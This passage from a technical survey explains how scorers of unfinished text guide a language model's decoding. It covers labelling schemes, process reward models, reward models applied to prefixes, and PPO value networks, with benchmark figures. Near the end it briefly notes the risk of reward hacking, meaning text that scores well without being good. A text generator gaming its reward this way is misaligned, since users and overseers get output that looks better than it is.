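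For graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores, one can divide the range into bins and train the network to predict a probability for each bin. Averaging the reward $r$ over the bins gives the expected reward $V$, and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ gives the exponential value $W$ at any temperature $\beta$. A scorer that has learned only the average reward can't give $W$, because it assigns the same number to a prefix that always earns 0.5 and a prefix that earns 0 or 1 with equal chance.

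The choice of output format involves a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. A scorer with one output per vocabulary token reads the prefix once and rates every possible next token. A scorer with a single output must read each candidate token along with the prefix, so rating the whole vocabulary would take tens of thousands of runs per step. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the 20 tokens that the generator rates most likely. They feed in all 20 together, restrict the network's attention so that the candidates can't influence one another, and get the scores in one extra pass. The single-output version did better, and they suggest this is because it does more computation for each candidate. Training may also contribute, because a copied label describes only the token that the generator chose, so a multi-output scorer's outputs for all the other tokens get no direct correction at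 that position.

### When guidance changes the prefixes

In theory, the best prediction is defined at every prefix, but a finite network fits best where it has the most data. If all the training outputs come from the unsteered generator, most of the data covers prefixes that generator typically produces, and guidance leads away from them. Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring of eight candidate blocks five times in a row. Unsteered sampling would land in the top eighth all five times in only about one of every 33,000 outputs. Following the scorer's predictions therefore leads to text unlike most of its training data, where those predictions may no longer be accurate.

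The starting traces in Value-Guided Search come from four model sizes, which helps a little because some are better than anything the small model usually writes. Zhou and colleagues tackle the problem directly, with a loop adapted from DAgger, a 2011 method for training systems to imitate an expert. In the first round, the frozen generator writes 16 outputs per question, and they train a scorer on the labels. In the second, the guided system begins each output, then guidance stops at a random point and the frozen generator finishes. They label these outputs and train a new scorer from scratch on the data from both rounds.

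The scorer now trains on steered prefixes, but the unsteered generator still produces the completions. The exact rule defines $W$ as an average over unsteered completions, so the target stays the same in every round and labels from earlier rounds remain valid.

The second round raised accuracy by 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH, and further rounds brought no major improvement. Some of that gain may come from more data, because the second scorer trained on both rounds together. A fairer comparison would give the one-round scorer an equal amount of unsteered data.

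Zhou and colleagues also prove that the average shortfall from the optimal policy shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, if the network can represent the true distribution of labels. Their bound has the number of possible tokens as a factor, so it is more useful for showing how the shortfall changes than how large it is. For pass-or-fail labels, the bound's leading term grows with $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the chance of success. That quantity is 1 when half the completions succeed, about 4.4 when 5% do, and about 32 when 0.1% do. A scorer is harder to train when success is rare, as one would expect when nearly all the labels are 0.

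In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (ACL, July 2026), Liu and colleagues also collect new data from the guided system, but they let it write the whole output. They sample four outputs per prompt, label every prefix of each output with that output's reward, and train the scorer with squared error. From the second round onwards, the labels therefore describe what happens when guidance continues, and the training target changes whenever the scorer does.

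The two-branch tree from the previous section shows the advantage and the drawback. At $\beta=0.1$, labels from a second round would raise the value of the right branch from 0.05 to nearly 1, and the program would correctly switch to it. But these labels leave out the KL penalty for the later steering, so they overshoot the exact value of 0.70. At $\beta=1$, this omission would make the program choose the wrong branch, because second-round labels would value the right branch at 0.125, above the certain 0.1 on the left, while its exact value is only 0.08.

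In Liu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, a second round of data collection raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it to 3.15. For summaries, the unsteered generator scored 3.2, and the second round raised the steered system's reward from 4.25 to 4.3. A learned model assigned these rewards, and it was apparently the same model that labelled the training data, so part of the improvement could reflect its quirks. GPT-4 preferred the two-round system's dialogue replies to the unsteered generator's 77.5% of the time, but that test did not include the one-round system. Repeated collection clearly helps on these measures, slightly to moderately, and each round requires more training.

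### What is lost in translation

A scorer trained on a reward model's labels can be less accurate than the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues measured this on pairs of replies for which people had recorded which one they preferred. The reward model gave the preferred reply the higher score in 70.9% of 1,500 test pairs. For two prefix scorers trained on its scores, the figure was 62.9% with copied labels and 63.1% with bootstrapped labels, which use the scorer's own later predictions as targets. Guessing would get 50%, so both scorers lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over chance.

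The scorers were judging complete replies, so the drop can't be explained by the difficulty of predicting how a reply will end. Size can't explain it either, because the reward model and the scorers all started from the same small language model. Nor had the scorers memorised their training data, since they reached at most about 63% on the training pairs, where the reward model reached 80.4%. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy training data. A difference in training data may also have contributed, because the reward model was trained on the collection of dialogues the test came from, while the scorers were trained on the generator's replies to Reddit conversations.

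Even so, using these scorers to choose among blocks produced substantially better replies than the unsteered generator did. It did not match best-of-N, which scored finished replies with the reward model itself.

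## One label for many steps

The scorer in Value-Guided Search had only about one final label for every 5,800 training positions. Each label applies to a whole solution, so it doesn't identify the line that ruined a failed solution, and a successful solution may contain bad lines that the model later repaired. Working out which positions led to success or failure is called the credit assignment problem, a long-standing difficulty in reinforcement learning.

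### How many roll-outs a comparison takes

Suppose a program wants to know which of two unfinished solutions is better. It completes each one $n$ times and compares the success rates. If the true chances of success are $p$ and $q$, the gap between them equals two standard errors when

$$n = \frac{4\,[\,p(1-p) + q(1-q)\,]}{(p-q)^2}$$

For chances of 30% and 10%, this gives 30 roll-outs of each prefix, and for 30% and 28%, about 4,000. With that many roll-outs, the better prefix comes out ahead about 98% of the time. With only eight of each, the program would rank the 30% prefix above the 28% one only slightly more than half the time. Reasoning models need a lot of computation for these comparisons. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, unguided responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 12,793 tokens, so the closer comparison would take about 100 million tokens if made near the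 start of a solution.

Differences between early prefixes are often this small. The value of a prefix starts at the overall success rate $p$, say 0.3, and ends at 0 or 1. At each point in between, it equals the average of the values that could come next. The expected squared changes therefore add up to $p(1-p)$, here 0.21, however long the output is. If this total is spread evenly over 20 steps, the typical change is about 10 percentage points. If it is spread over 10,000 tokens, the typical change is less than half a point.

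The changes are uneven. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, argue that in mathematics and medical questions only a few "decision tokens", such as the choice of a formula, have much effect on the outcome. Some of these come early, but many openings just restate the problem or introduce notation, and the choices that decide the outcome come later.

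Tran and colleagues find the decision points by arranging several responses to one prompt as a tree and giving each prefix the average outcome of the responses that pass through it. The value can then change only where responses diverge. This needs no extra roll-outs, but the estimates are poor once the paths have split, because a prefix with only one response gets a value of 0 or 1. They use the method to retrain generators, not to steer them. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 87.0% on MATH, compared with 82.4% when trained with a method that gives every token in a response the same credit.

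### Spreading one label over a completion

A scorer can learn from 4,000 similar prefixes instead of needing 4,000 roll-outs from one. This is the main reason to copy a completion's final label to every position in it, the change that helped most in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Copying adds little computation, since the text already exists and the network can make predictions at many positions in one pass. But all the copies reflect the same random outcome, and only new completions can average out that randomness.

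Long completions can also dominate training. Suppose a batch contains eight completions of 2,000 tokens and one of 16,000. If every position counts equally, the long one accounts for half the loss, and the nine labels average out noise only as well as about 3.6 equally weighted labels would. Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing each completion's loss by its length, but this introduces the bias towards short completions described in the previous section.

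### Learning from the next prediction

Another way to reduce noise is bootstrapping, in which the scorer's own later predictions serve as training targets. It relies on the fact that the value of an unfinished prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities. For an output of $n$ tokens, Mudgal and colleagues minimise

$$\ell_Q(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(V_\theta(x_{1:i}) - \dot v_i\right)^2, \qquad v_i = \begin{cases} \sum_{t} P(t \mid x_{1:i})\,V_\theta(x_{1:i}\,t) & \text{if } i < n \\ r(x_{1:n}) & \text{if } i = n \end{cases}$$

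Here $V_\theta$ is the scorer, $P$ is the generator and the sum runs over every possible next token $t$. The dot means that training treats the target as a fixed number, so each update moves the prediction towards the target. Only the last position uses the real label.

The target has less variance than a copied label because it averages over all possible next tokens, so a lucky completion no longer gives a high label to every prefix in it. But it is biased, because early in training most of the targets are guesses, and information about the reward has to spread backwards from the end. Small errors can also add up. If every prediction is 0.0001 above its target, the prediction 5,000 tokens before the end is 0.5 too high.

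Training also needs the generator's next-token probabilities and a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the target includes these probabilities, the training text can come from any source, unlike with copied labels.

Zhou and colleagues argue against bootstrapping because, they say, it is notoriously unstable with deep networks and unnecessary for text, where final labels already provide a fixed target. Avoiding it is a reasonable default, but Mudgal and colleagues' results give bootstrapping some support. Their bootstrapped scorer and the one trained on copied labels were almost equally accurate on finished replies, but differed starkly when used to steer block by block towards longer replies. With 6 candidates per block, the bootstrapped scorer matched best-of-N with 50 full replies, while the scorer with copied labels did worse. Steering requires forecasts for unfinished text,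 which the accuracy test didn't measure. Length may also be an especially favourable case for bootstrapping, because it depends partly on when the generator happens to draw the end token, which makes copied labels noisy.

Tran and colleagues describe the usual way to mix the two kinds of target, which uses a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is 0, the target is the next prediction, which has the lowest variance and the highest bias. When $\lambda$ is 1, the target is the actual outcome, which has no bias but higher variance.

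### Several roll-outs at each step

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps without human annotators, using several roll-outs from the end of each step. The paper used the resulting PRM to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with reinforcement learning. Choosing among the trained model's solutions with the same PRM then raised accuracy from 84.1% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 33.0% to 43.5% on MATH.

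More roll-outs make each label less noisy, but the total number of completions rises quickly. Zhang and colleagues used eight per step, which still leaves a standard error of 16 percentage points when the true chance is 30%. At that rate, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions, and a long reasoning trace with 300 line breaks would need 2,400, whereas Wang and colleagues used only four. If the aim is only to predict the average outcome, it is probably better to use the same number of completions on more prefixes, with one completion each.

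Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of turning the eight results into a label. A soft label is the fraction of completions that succeed. A hard label counts the step as correct if at least one does. Under the hard rule, a step with a 30% chance of success gets a positive label 94% of the time, and a step with a 10% chance gets one 57% of the time. Hard labels therefore indicate whether the model can still succeed but blur the differences in probability that a value model needs. The two kinds performed about equally well on the raw data, but hard labels did substantially better after they filtered out doubtful labels.

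A fixed cut-off can also reject good steps on hard problems, where the chance of success may be low even after a good step. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which concerns tests that reveal software bugs, instead judges a step by comparing its success rate with that of the prefix before it. People who checked 450 step labels corrected 46 of them, or about 10%.

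### Correct steps and promising steps

Even perfectly measured success rates would not show which steps are correct. Suppose a model has to count the divisors of 360 (there are 24). One draft begins with a plan to test every whole number from 1 to 360. The method is valid, but a small model may lose count, so perhaps only 20% of completions reach 24. Another draft begins "$360 = 2^3 \times 3^2 \times 5$, so it has $4 \times 3 = 12$ divisors". This is wrong because it ignores the 5, which doubles the count. But if the model often checks its work, perhaps 60% of completions still reach 24. A scorer of step correctness should therefore score the first draft higher, while a value model should score the second higher.

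Labelling instructions show this difference. In *VersaPRM* (2025), an accurate step that takes a logical approach can count as good even if it turns out to lead in the wrong direction. PRM800K, the set of human labels used in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, has three ratings. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. The labellers saw the final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it.

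In the first phase of that project, each solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positive steps. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made slow progress. A scorer that rewards only correctness could lead a generator to do the same. In the second phase, the labellers worked through complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

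Human labels have no roll-out noise and don't depend on which model will finish the solution, but they are expensive and are biased estimates of the chance of success. A judging model is cheaper. The table adds a judging model and the *Math-Shepherd* data to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of human and roll-out labels from the first section.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Finding the first error |
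|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-outs, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Roll-outs, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Excluding the older *Math-Shepherd* data, the two measures rank the label sources in opposite orders, although the differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small. The results on hard problems fit the divisor example. When success is rare, a scorer that has learned success rates will tend to give correct steps low scores. On Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on the new roll-out labels accepted only 54.4% of fully correct solutions, while the one trained on human labels accepted 86.3%. On the much easier GSM8K, the figures were 91.2% and 95.3%.

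Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions on which the judging model and the roll-outs agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter produces cleaner labels partly by removing cases like the two divisor drafts, where correctness and eventual success do not match.

Judging models are also better at some kinds of label than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search for information before answering. Its judge's labels agreed with a human audit 84% of the time. A second audit, by a frontier model, measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added useful new information. The last figure is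 rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but steps of this kind make up most of a long mathematical solution.

Wang and colleagues used two of these PRMs to guide their 1.5-billion-parameter generator through long reasoning traces. Search averaged 40.2% with Zhang and colleagues' released PRM and 41.6% with the one from *Math-Shepherd*, compared with 39.7% for majority voting and 45.7% for Wang and colleagues' own value model. They suspect that the long traces were too unlike the PRMs' training data. If so, the result is only weak evidence about which target is better.

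### Combining step labels with final labels

Step labels are precise but scarce, while final labels are vague but plentiful. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine them in a scorer that tracks whether the reasoning so far is valid, meaning that it contains no unresolved error. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, but modern reasoning models often notice a mistake and fix it. At each step $t$, the scorer therefore predicts a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes invalid reasoning. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, and $g_0 = 1$, then

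$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

For example, if the reasoning is valid with probability 0.9 and the next step has a break probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.1, the new value is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. Training uses cross-entropy to compare any available step label with $g_t$, or the final label with the last $g$ if that is the only label. The last $g$ depends on every earlier break and repair probability, so training on one final label can adjust them all.

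Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer on a fifth of PRM800K, mixed with three times as many solutions that had only final labels. The scorer then guided a 1.7-billion-parameter generator in beam search. At each step the search extended four prefixes in 12 ways each and kept the best four of the 48 results. Accuracy was 79.8% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and 67.9% on problems from Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. With a scorer trained by copying final labels to every step, accuracy was 4.9 points lower on both, at 74.9% and 63.0%.

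This was the most favourable setting. The gains were 2.9 and 1.8 points with four extensions per prefix instead of 12, and 0.5 and 1.0 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter scorer and 12 extensions. The average gain in best-of-N was 0.5 points.

Gan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using eight extensions per prefix and averaging scores across the two benchmarks. The full method scored 72.2%. Without final labels it fell to 59.7%, and without step labels to 69.5%. Simple copying averages 70.0% in the same setting, so the break-and-repair structure brought no benefit without step labels. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered the full method's score to 68.9%, and preventing final labels from adjusting earlier steps lowered it to 65.5%.

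The last result is a little surprising, because most of the direct correction from a final label goes to the last few steps. Each intervening step multiplies the label's effect on an earlier step by $1-\alpha-\beta$. This factor had a median of 0.092 in the trained scorer, so the effect typically shrinks about tenfold per step. Earlier steps may benefit mainly because the same network scores every position.

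The score $g_t$ rates the text so far rather than predicting how it will end, yet it guided search better than copied final labels did. A slightly wrong target with cleaner labels can evidently beat a better target with noisy ones. The comparison wasn't an ideal test of copying, though, because the final labels came from a public collection of solutions, not from roll-outs of the generator being steered.

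### Scores that come with a reliability estimate

A score of 0.3 can mean that every similar-looking prefix has a 30% chance of success, or that 30% of them are almost certain to succeed and the rest almost certain to fail, but the scorer can't tell them apart. With one roll-out per prefix, the labels look the same in both cases. With 16 roll-outs, a prefix usually succeeds three to seven times in the first case, and nearly always or almost never in the second.

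Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM to use this information. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts a Beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, over the prefix's chance of success. The mean $\mu$ is the ordinary score, and the concentration $c$ sets how narrow the curve is. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(c+1)}$, so a score of 0.3 has an uncertainty of about 0.20 at $c=4$ and 0.05 at $c=99$. Training maximises the probability of the observed number of successes $K$ out of $N=16$ roll-outs:

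$$p(K) = \binom{N}{K}\,\frac{B\big(K+\mu c,\; N-K+(1-\mu)c\big)}{B\big(\mu c,\; (1-\mu)c\big)}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. An extra term penalises high concentration when $\mu$ is far from $K/N$.

Cross-entropy on the noisy fraction $K/N$ has the true average chance as its best prediction, so Li and colleagues seem to overstate their objection that standard training treats $K/N$ as if it were the true chance. Their loss adds an estimate of how much the chance varies among prefixes that look alike to the scorer.

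BetaPRM was trained on about 565,000 solutions and tested on mathematics problems with images. In best-of-16 selection, it beat a standard PRM trained on the same data by an average of 1.29 to 3.37 points, depending on the underlying model. The two PRMs were about equally good at detecting wrong steps. Part of the gain may come from the selection rule, because the standard PRM only averaged its step scores, while BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty, with two adjustable settings, for uncertain steps.

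The reliability estimate can also save computation. In a second experiment, the program wrote four solutions and stopped if the best one's pessimistic score exceeded every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise it returned to a weak or uncertain step in a leading alternative and sampled four new continuations from there, up to a total of 16 candidates. Compared with always writing 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Li and colleagues also tried a standard PRM with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ as its uncertainty. Accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower than with BetaPRM. That formula depends only on the score, so it gives both kinds of 0.3 the same uncertainty.

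The method needs several roll-outs from each prefix. With only one, the formula gives a success probability of $\mu$ for any $c$, so the scorer can't learn its reliability. Li and colleagues know of only one public PRM data set that reports success counts, which is why they tested on problems with images. The data for Value-Guided Search has one completion per prefix, so training BetaPRM on the same number of prefixes from similar traces, with 16 roll-outs each, would take 16 times as many completions.

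## Scorers borrowed from other training

Collecting roll-outs or step labels takes a lot of compute or labor, so researchers often steer with a model that already exists. Tuning a generator on human preferences yields several candidates: a reward model that rates whole replies, sometimes a value network, and the tuned generator itself, whose probabilities can be compared with those of the untuned version. These models were not built to guide decoding, and some do it much better than others.

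### Reward models for whole answers

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, took the most direct route and applied an ordinary reward model to every prefix. At each step, the program takes the $k$ tokens that the generator rates most likely and gives each token $t$ the score

$$\log P(t \mid s) + w\,r(st)$$

where $s$ is the prefix, $r$ is the reward model and $w$ is the strength of guidance. It then picks the highest-scoring token or samples from the scores. The rule has the same form as the one in Controlled Decoding, with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$, but here $r$ has learned only from complete replies.

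With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA generator, the average reward of chat replies was 19.56% higher than with unsteered greedy decoding. The same reward model steered and graded the replies, so this figure is weak evidence of quality. GPT-4 rated the steered reply as better or equally good in 64.33% of comparisons, but because this measure includes ties, even two equally good systems would score above 50%. More tellingly, the reward rose with $w$ only up to a point and then fell. If the prefix scores had accurately predicted the final score, heavier weighting should have kept helping. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large $w$ favours short-term reward. Researchers still compare new methods with ARGS, as in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

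A reward model trained on people's choices between two replies usually minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the other one, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. This loss depends only on the scores of finished replies. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that training can therefore leave prefixes with arbitrary scores.

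Suppose the prompt is "Is a whale a fish?" and the generator writes each answer in two pieces, an opening word and the rest. Here are two possible scorers.

| Text so far | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| No, it is a mammal. | 2 | 2 |
| Yes, it is. | −1 | −1 |
| No, it is a reptile. | −2 | −2 |
| Yes, like a shark. | −3 | −3 |
| No | 1 | −1 |
| Yes | −1 | 1 |

Scorers A and B have the same loss on any set of comparisons between finished answers. But if the generator gives both openings equal probability and $w = 1$, it opens with "No" 88% of the time under scorer A and 12% under scorer B. Rashid and colleagues describe an even simpler failure, in which the scorer gives 0 to every prefix and the correct score to every finished answer, so guidance has no effect until the last token.

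The theorem concerns what training permits, but real networks may do better because they apply some of what they learned from full replies to partial ones. The direct evidence is mixed. Rashid and colleagues asked two people which summary looked more promising in each of 40 pairs, some of them cut short. A whole-answer reward model agreed with them on 80% of the uncut pairs, but on only 50% of those cut at a quarter of their length, 43% at half and 50% at three-quarters. Each length had at most ten pairs, so these figures are very rough.

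By contrast, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* that the scores of partial and finished replies were positively correlated. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the finished reply contains the partial one. But they also used a small reward model, trained on people's preferences, to choose chat replies block by block, trying more candidates for the early blocks. With the same computing budget, this beat best-of-N for all eight generators they tested, which would be hard to explain if the scores of partial replies were arbitrary.

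### Training on shortened replies

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose PARGS, which cuts both replies in a pair after the same number of tokens and trains the reward model to prefer the winner's prefix. This again copies the final label to the prefix, but the label is now a comparison between two replies. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a reply with the first opening beats a reply with the second. But those replies come from the preference data, so the scores reflect how replies in that data continue from a prefix, and the generator may continue differently.

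On Reddit summaries, PARGS had an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, as measured with a separate reward model. On dialogue, the increase from −0.97 with ARGS to −0.88 with PARGS was well within the noise, and best-of-10 scored much higher at 0.17.

PARGS also has a theoretical limitation, because it doesn't sample from the tilted distribution for finished replies. Its rule for the next token is proportional to the ratio of two distributions, one over prefixes of length $i$ tilted by their scores and the other over prefixes of length $i-1$ tilted by theirs. Summing the first distribution over its last token does not generally give the second. Rashid and colleagues accept this because the rule is fast, whereas the exact one needs a sum over every possible completion.

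### Score consistency

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) define *score consistency*, the property that whole-answer reward models seem to lack. A scorer has it if, whenever it rates one finished reply at least as high as another, it also rates each prefix of the first at least as high as the equally long prefix of the second. They argue that a greedy search guided by such a scorer will reach the scorer's highest-rated reply, because every prefix of that reply ranks first.

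The definition is weak enough to allow a scorer that gives 0 to every unfinished prefix, which leaves a greedy search with only ties. Requiring strict preferences would exclude this scorer, but no scorer can meet that requirement when good and bad endings are mixed. In the whale example, the best answer starts with "No", the second best with "Yes" and the third with "No", so "No" would have to score both higher and lower than "Yes".

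The idea is more useful as a measurement. Xie and colleagues took pairs of chat replies, cut them after a given number of tokens, and counted how often the preferred reply's prefix got the higher score. With existing reward models, it did so 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50, where guessing would get 50%. It would be unreasonable to expect 100%, since the reward model in ARGS matched people's choices only 74.58% of the time even on complete replies, and five tokens often give almost no information about what follows. The gap between the two replies' scores also grows with length. A 13-billion-parameter reward model reached 63% of its largest gap by token 15, while a small DeBERTa model needed 35 tokens to reach about the same share of its own.

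At every length, the same reward models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 more than 65% of the time on which prefix was better. Together, the two results suggest that a whole-answer reward model can judge the text so far reasonably well but is poor at predicting how it will end.

Xie and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs of randomly shortened answers, which kept the labels of the full pairs. A larger reward model also scored each shortened pair, and training ignored the pair if that model disagreed with the label. The larger model was itself a whole-answer reward model applied to prefixes, but without this filter the steered text became repetitive, as in a recipe for scrambled eggs that ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

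After retraining, agreement was above 55% at 5 tokens and about 65% at 50, a gain of around five points at 50 tokens and little or no gain at 5. Retraining improved results more for scoring blocks than for scoring single tokens. GPT-4 rated replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator with block-by-block beam search as at least as good as unsteered ones 74.3% of the time, up from 68.0% with the original reward model. For ARGS, which scores single tokens, the figure rose from 56.3% to 57.0%.

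On GSM8K, ARGS with the original reward model cut the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter generator from 54.0% to 45.5%. The retrained scorer raised it only to 52.5%. With the same retrained scorer, block-by-block search improved from 57.5% to 61.0%, but best-of-8, which scores only finished solutions, improved more, from 50.5% to 61.0%. Much of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from better judgments of complete solutions rather than from consistency.

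### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one call

ARGS and PARGS call the scorer once for each candidate token. Rashid and colleagues estimated that, with ten candidates, a small DeBERTa scorer adds 47% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter generator. For the much smaller GPT2-large, the same scorer adds 4.3 times the generator's own computation.

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the repeated calls with a scorer called FaRMA, which has one output per vocabulary token. Its training alternates between two losses. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on complete replies. The second pushes the scores on prefixes towards the rule

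$$V(s) = \max_t V(st)$$

This is bootstrapping, as in Controlled Decoding, but the target is the highest next score instead of the average. When applied through to the end of the reply, it gives each prefix the reward of the best reply that could follow, however unlikely the generator is to produce it.

Rashid and colleagues justify this target with an example much like the two-branch tree. One prefix has two equally likely endings, with rewards of 6 and −6, and another always leads to a reward of 4. A scorer trained on average reward scores the first prefix 0 and the second 4, although only the first can lead to the best reply. They conclude that the value of a prefix shouldn't depend on the generator.

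That conclusion is too strong if moving away from the generator carries a KL penalty. The soft value of the first prefix exceeds 4 only when the temperature $\beta$ is below about 3. FaRMA's target is the limit of the soft value as $\beta$ approaches zero. Taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary also tends to select a token that the scorer overrates.

In practice the method did well. The table shows average rewards from a separate reward model and the total time to generate the test replies. CARDS, another method for frozen generators, samples short segments and rejects those that a whole-answer reward model rates too low. PPO, a retraining method, is included for reference.

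| Method | Summaries: reward | Summaries: minutes | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

FaRMA was clearly faster, using about 107 model calls per summary, compared with 642 to 663 for the three methods that score candidates separately. The evidence that it also produces better text is fairly convincing for summaries, but the dialogue test had only 50 prompts, and its standard errors of up to 0.22 were too large to rank the best few methods.

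CARDS did well even though it relies on a borrowed reward model. It cuts the text where a unit of meaning seems to end, so its prefixes probably look more like finished replies. But its replies varied little. Ten replies to the same dialogue prompt had an average overlap of 0.86, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.24 for FaRMA.

### The value network left over from PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common reinforcement-learning method for retraining a generator. Alongside the generator, it trains a value network to predict, from each prefix, how much reward is still to come. PPO makes a choice more likely if the text turns out better than the value network predicted. Developers usually discard the value network after training, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, use it to steer the tuned generator.

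The value network suits the tuned generator because it learned from prefixes, and the generator wrote both those prefixes and their endings. A borrowed reward model has neither advantage. The value network's target also subtracts the KL penalty for the tokens still to come. If PPO reached the optimal generator for its objective, the network's ideal prediction would be the original generator's soft value, $\beta\log W(s)$. Real PPO runs stop well short of that optimum, so steering can still help.

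PPO-MCTS uses tree search. Before choosing each token, the program tries several short continuations, rates them with the value network, and favours the token it tried most often.

In one test, a tuned GPT2-large had to continue negative passages in a positive tone. It succeeded 52.4% of the time on its own and 86.7% with PPO-MCTS. An automatic classifier measured success, but people also preferred the tone of the PPO-MCTS text, by 49% to 27%. In other tests, the method cut a toxicity measure by 34% and raised a chatbot's win rate in human evaluations by 5 percentage points. When the generator wrote background knowledge for a question-answering model, the method raised that model's accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.1%.

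Liu and colleagues then replaced the value network with the reward model in the same search. On the tone task, success fell from 86.7% to 81.0% and the text became less fluent. The drop may have been modest because the continuations had at most 20 tokens and a few cheerful words already show the tone. On the chatbot task, where replies could run to 256 tokens, searching with the reward model gave an average reward of 1.70, compared with 1.72 without search and 1.75 with the value network.

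The value network was just as unreliable at scoring finished texts. When it chose the best of 50 finished continuations, the success rate was 51.5%, no better than a single unsteered attempt, while best-of-N with the reward model reached 72.2%. PPO never trains the value network to match the reward of a finished text, so this is the reverse of the mistake in ARGS, which scores partial texts with a reward model trained on finished ones.

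Search was also essential. Using the value network to reweight one token at a time, without looking ahead, succeeded only 62.5% of the time and produced much less fluent text. Training with PPO for ten times as many steps nearly matched PPO-MCTS, at 86.3%, but also reduced fluency.

With 50 trials per token and a value network as large as the generator, the method takes about 100 times as long as ordinary decoding, before savings from reusing parts of the tree. It also needs details of the PPO run that are often unavailable. For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues had to leave the KL penalty out of the search. They warn that this raises the risk of reward hacking, where text scores well without being good.

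### Scores from a tuned and an untuned model

Some popular tuning methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), never produce a value network. DPO adjusts the generator on preference pairs and does not train a separate reward model either. Comparing the tuned generator with its untuned version still gives a way to score prefixes. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with a small model. It divides a prefix's probability after tuning by its probability before tuning and takes the logarithm, so a prefix scores highly if tuning made it more likely.

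These scores are consistent with some reward by construction. Let $P$ now be the small untuned model and $\pi$ the tuned one, and define the reward of a finished output as $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{P(x)}$. The exponential value of a prefix is then

$$W(s) = \sum_{x \text{ starting with } s} \frac{P(x)}{P(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(x)}{P(x)} = \frac{\pi(s)}{P(s)}$$

So $\beta$ times the log-ratio at any prefix is exactly the soft value for this reward. If two tuned versions of the same model assign the same probability to every finished answer, they must also assign the same probability to every prefix. This rules out the whale problem and keeps small errors from growing with length.

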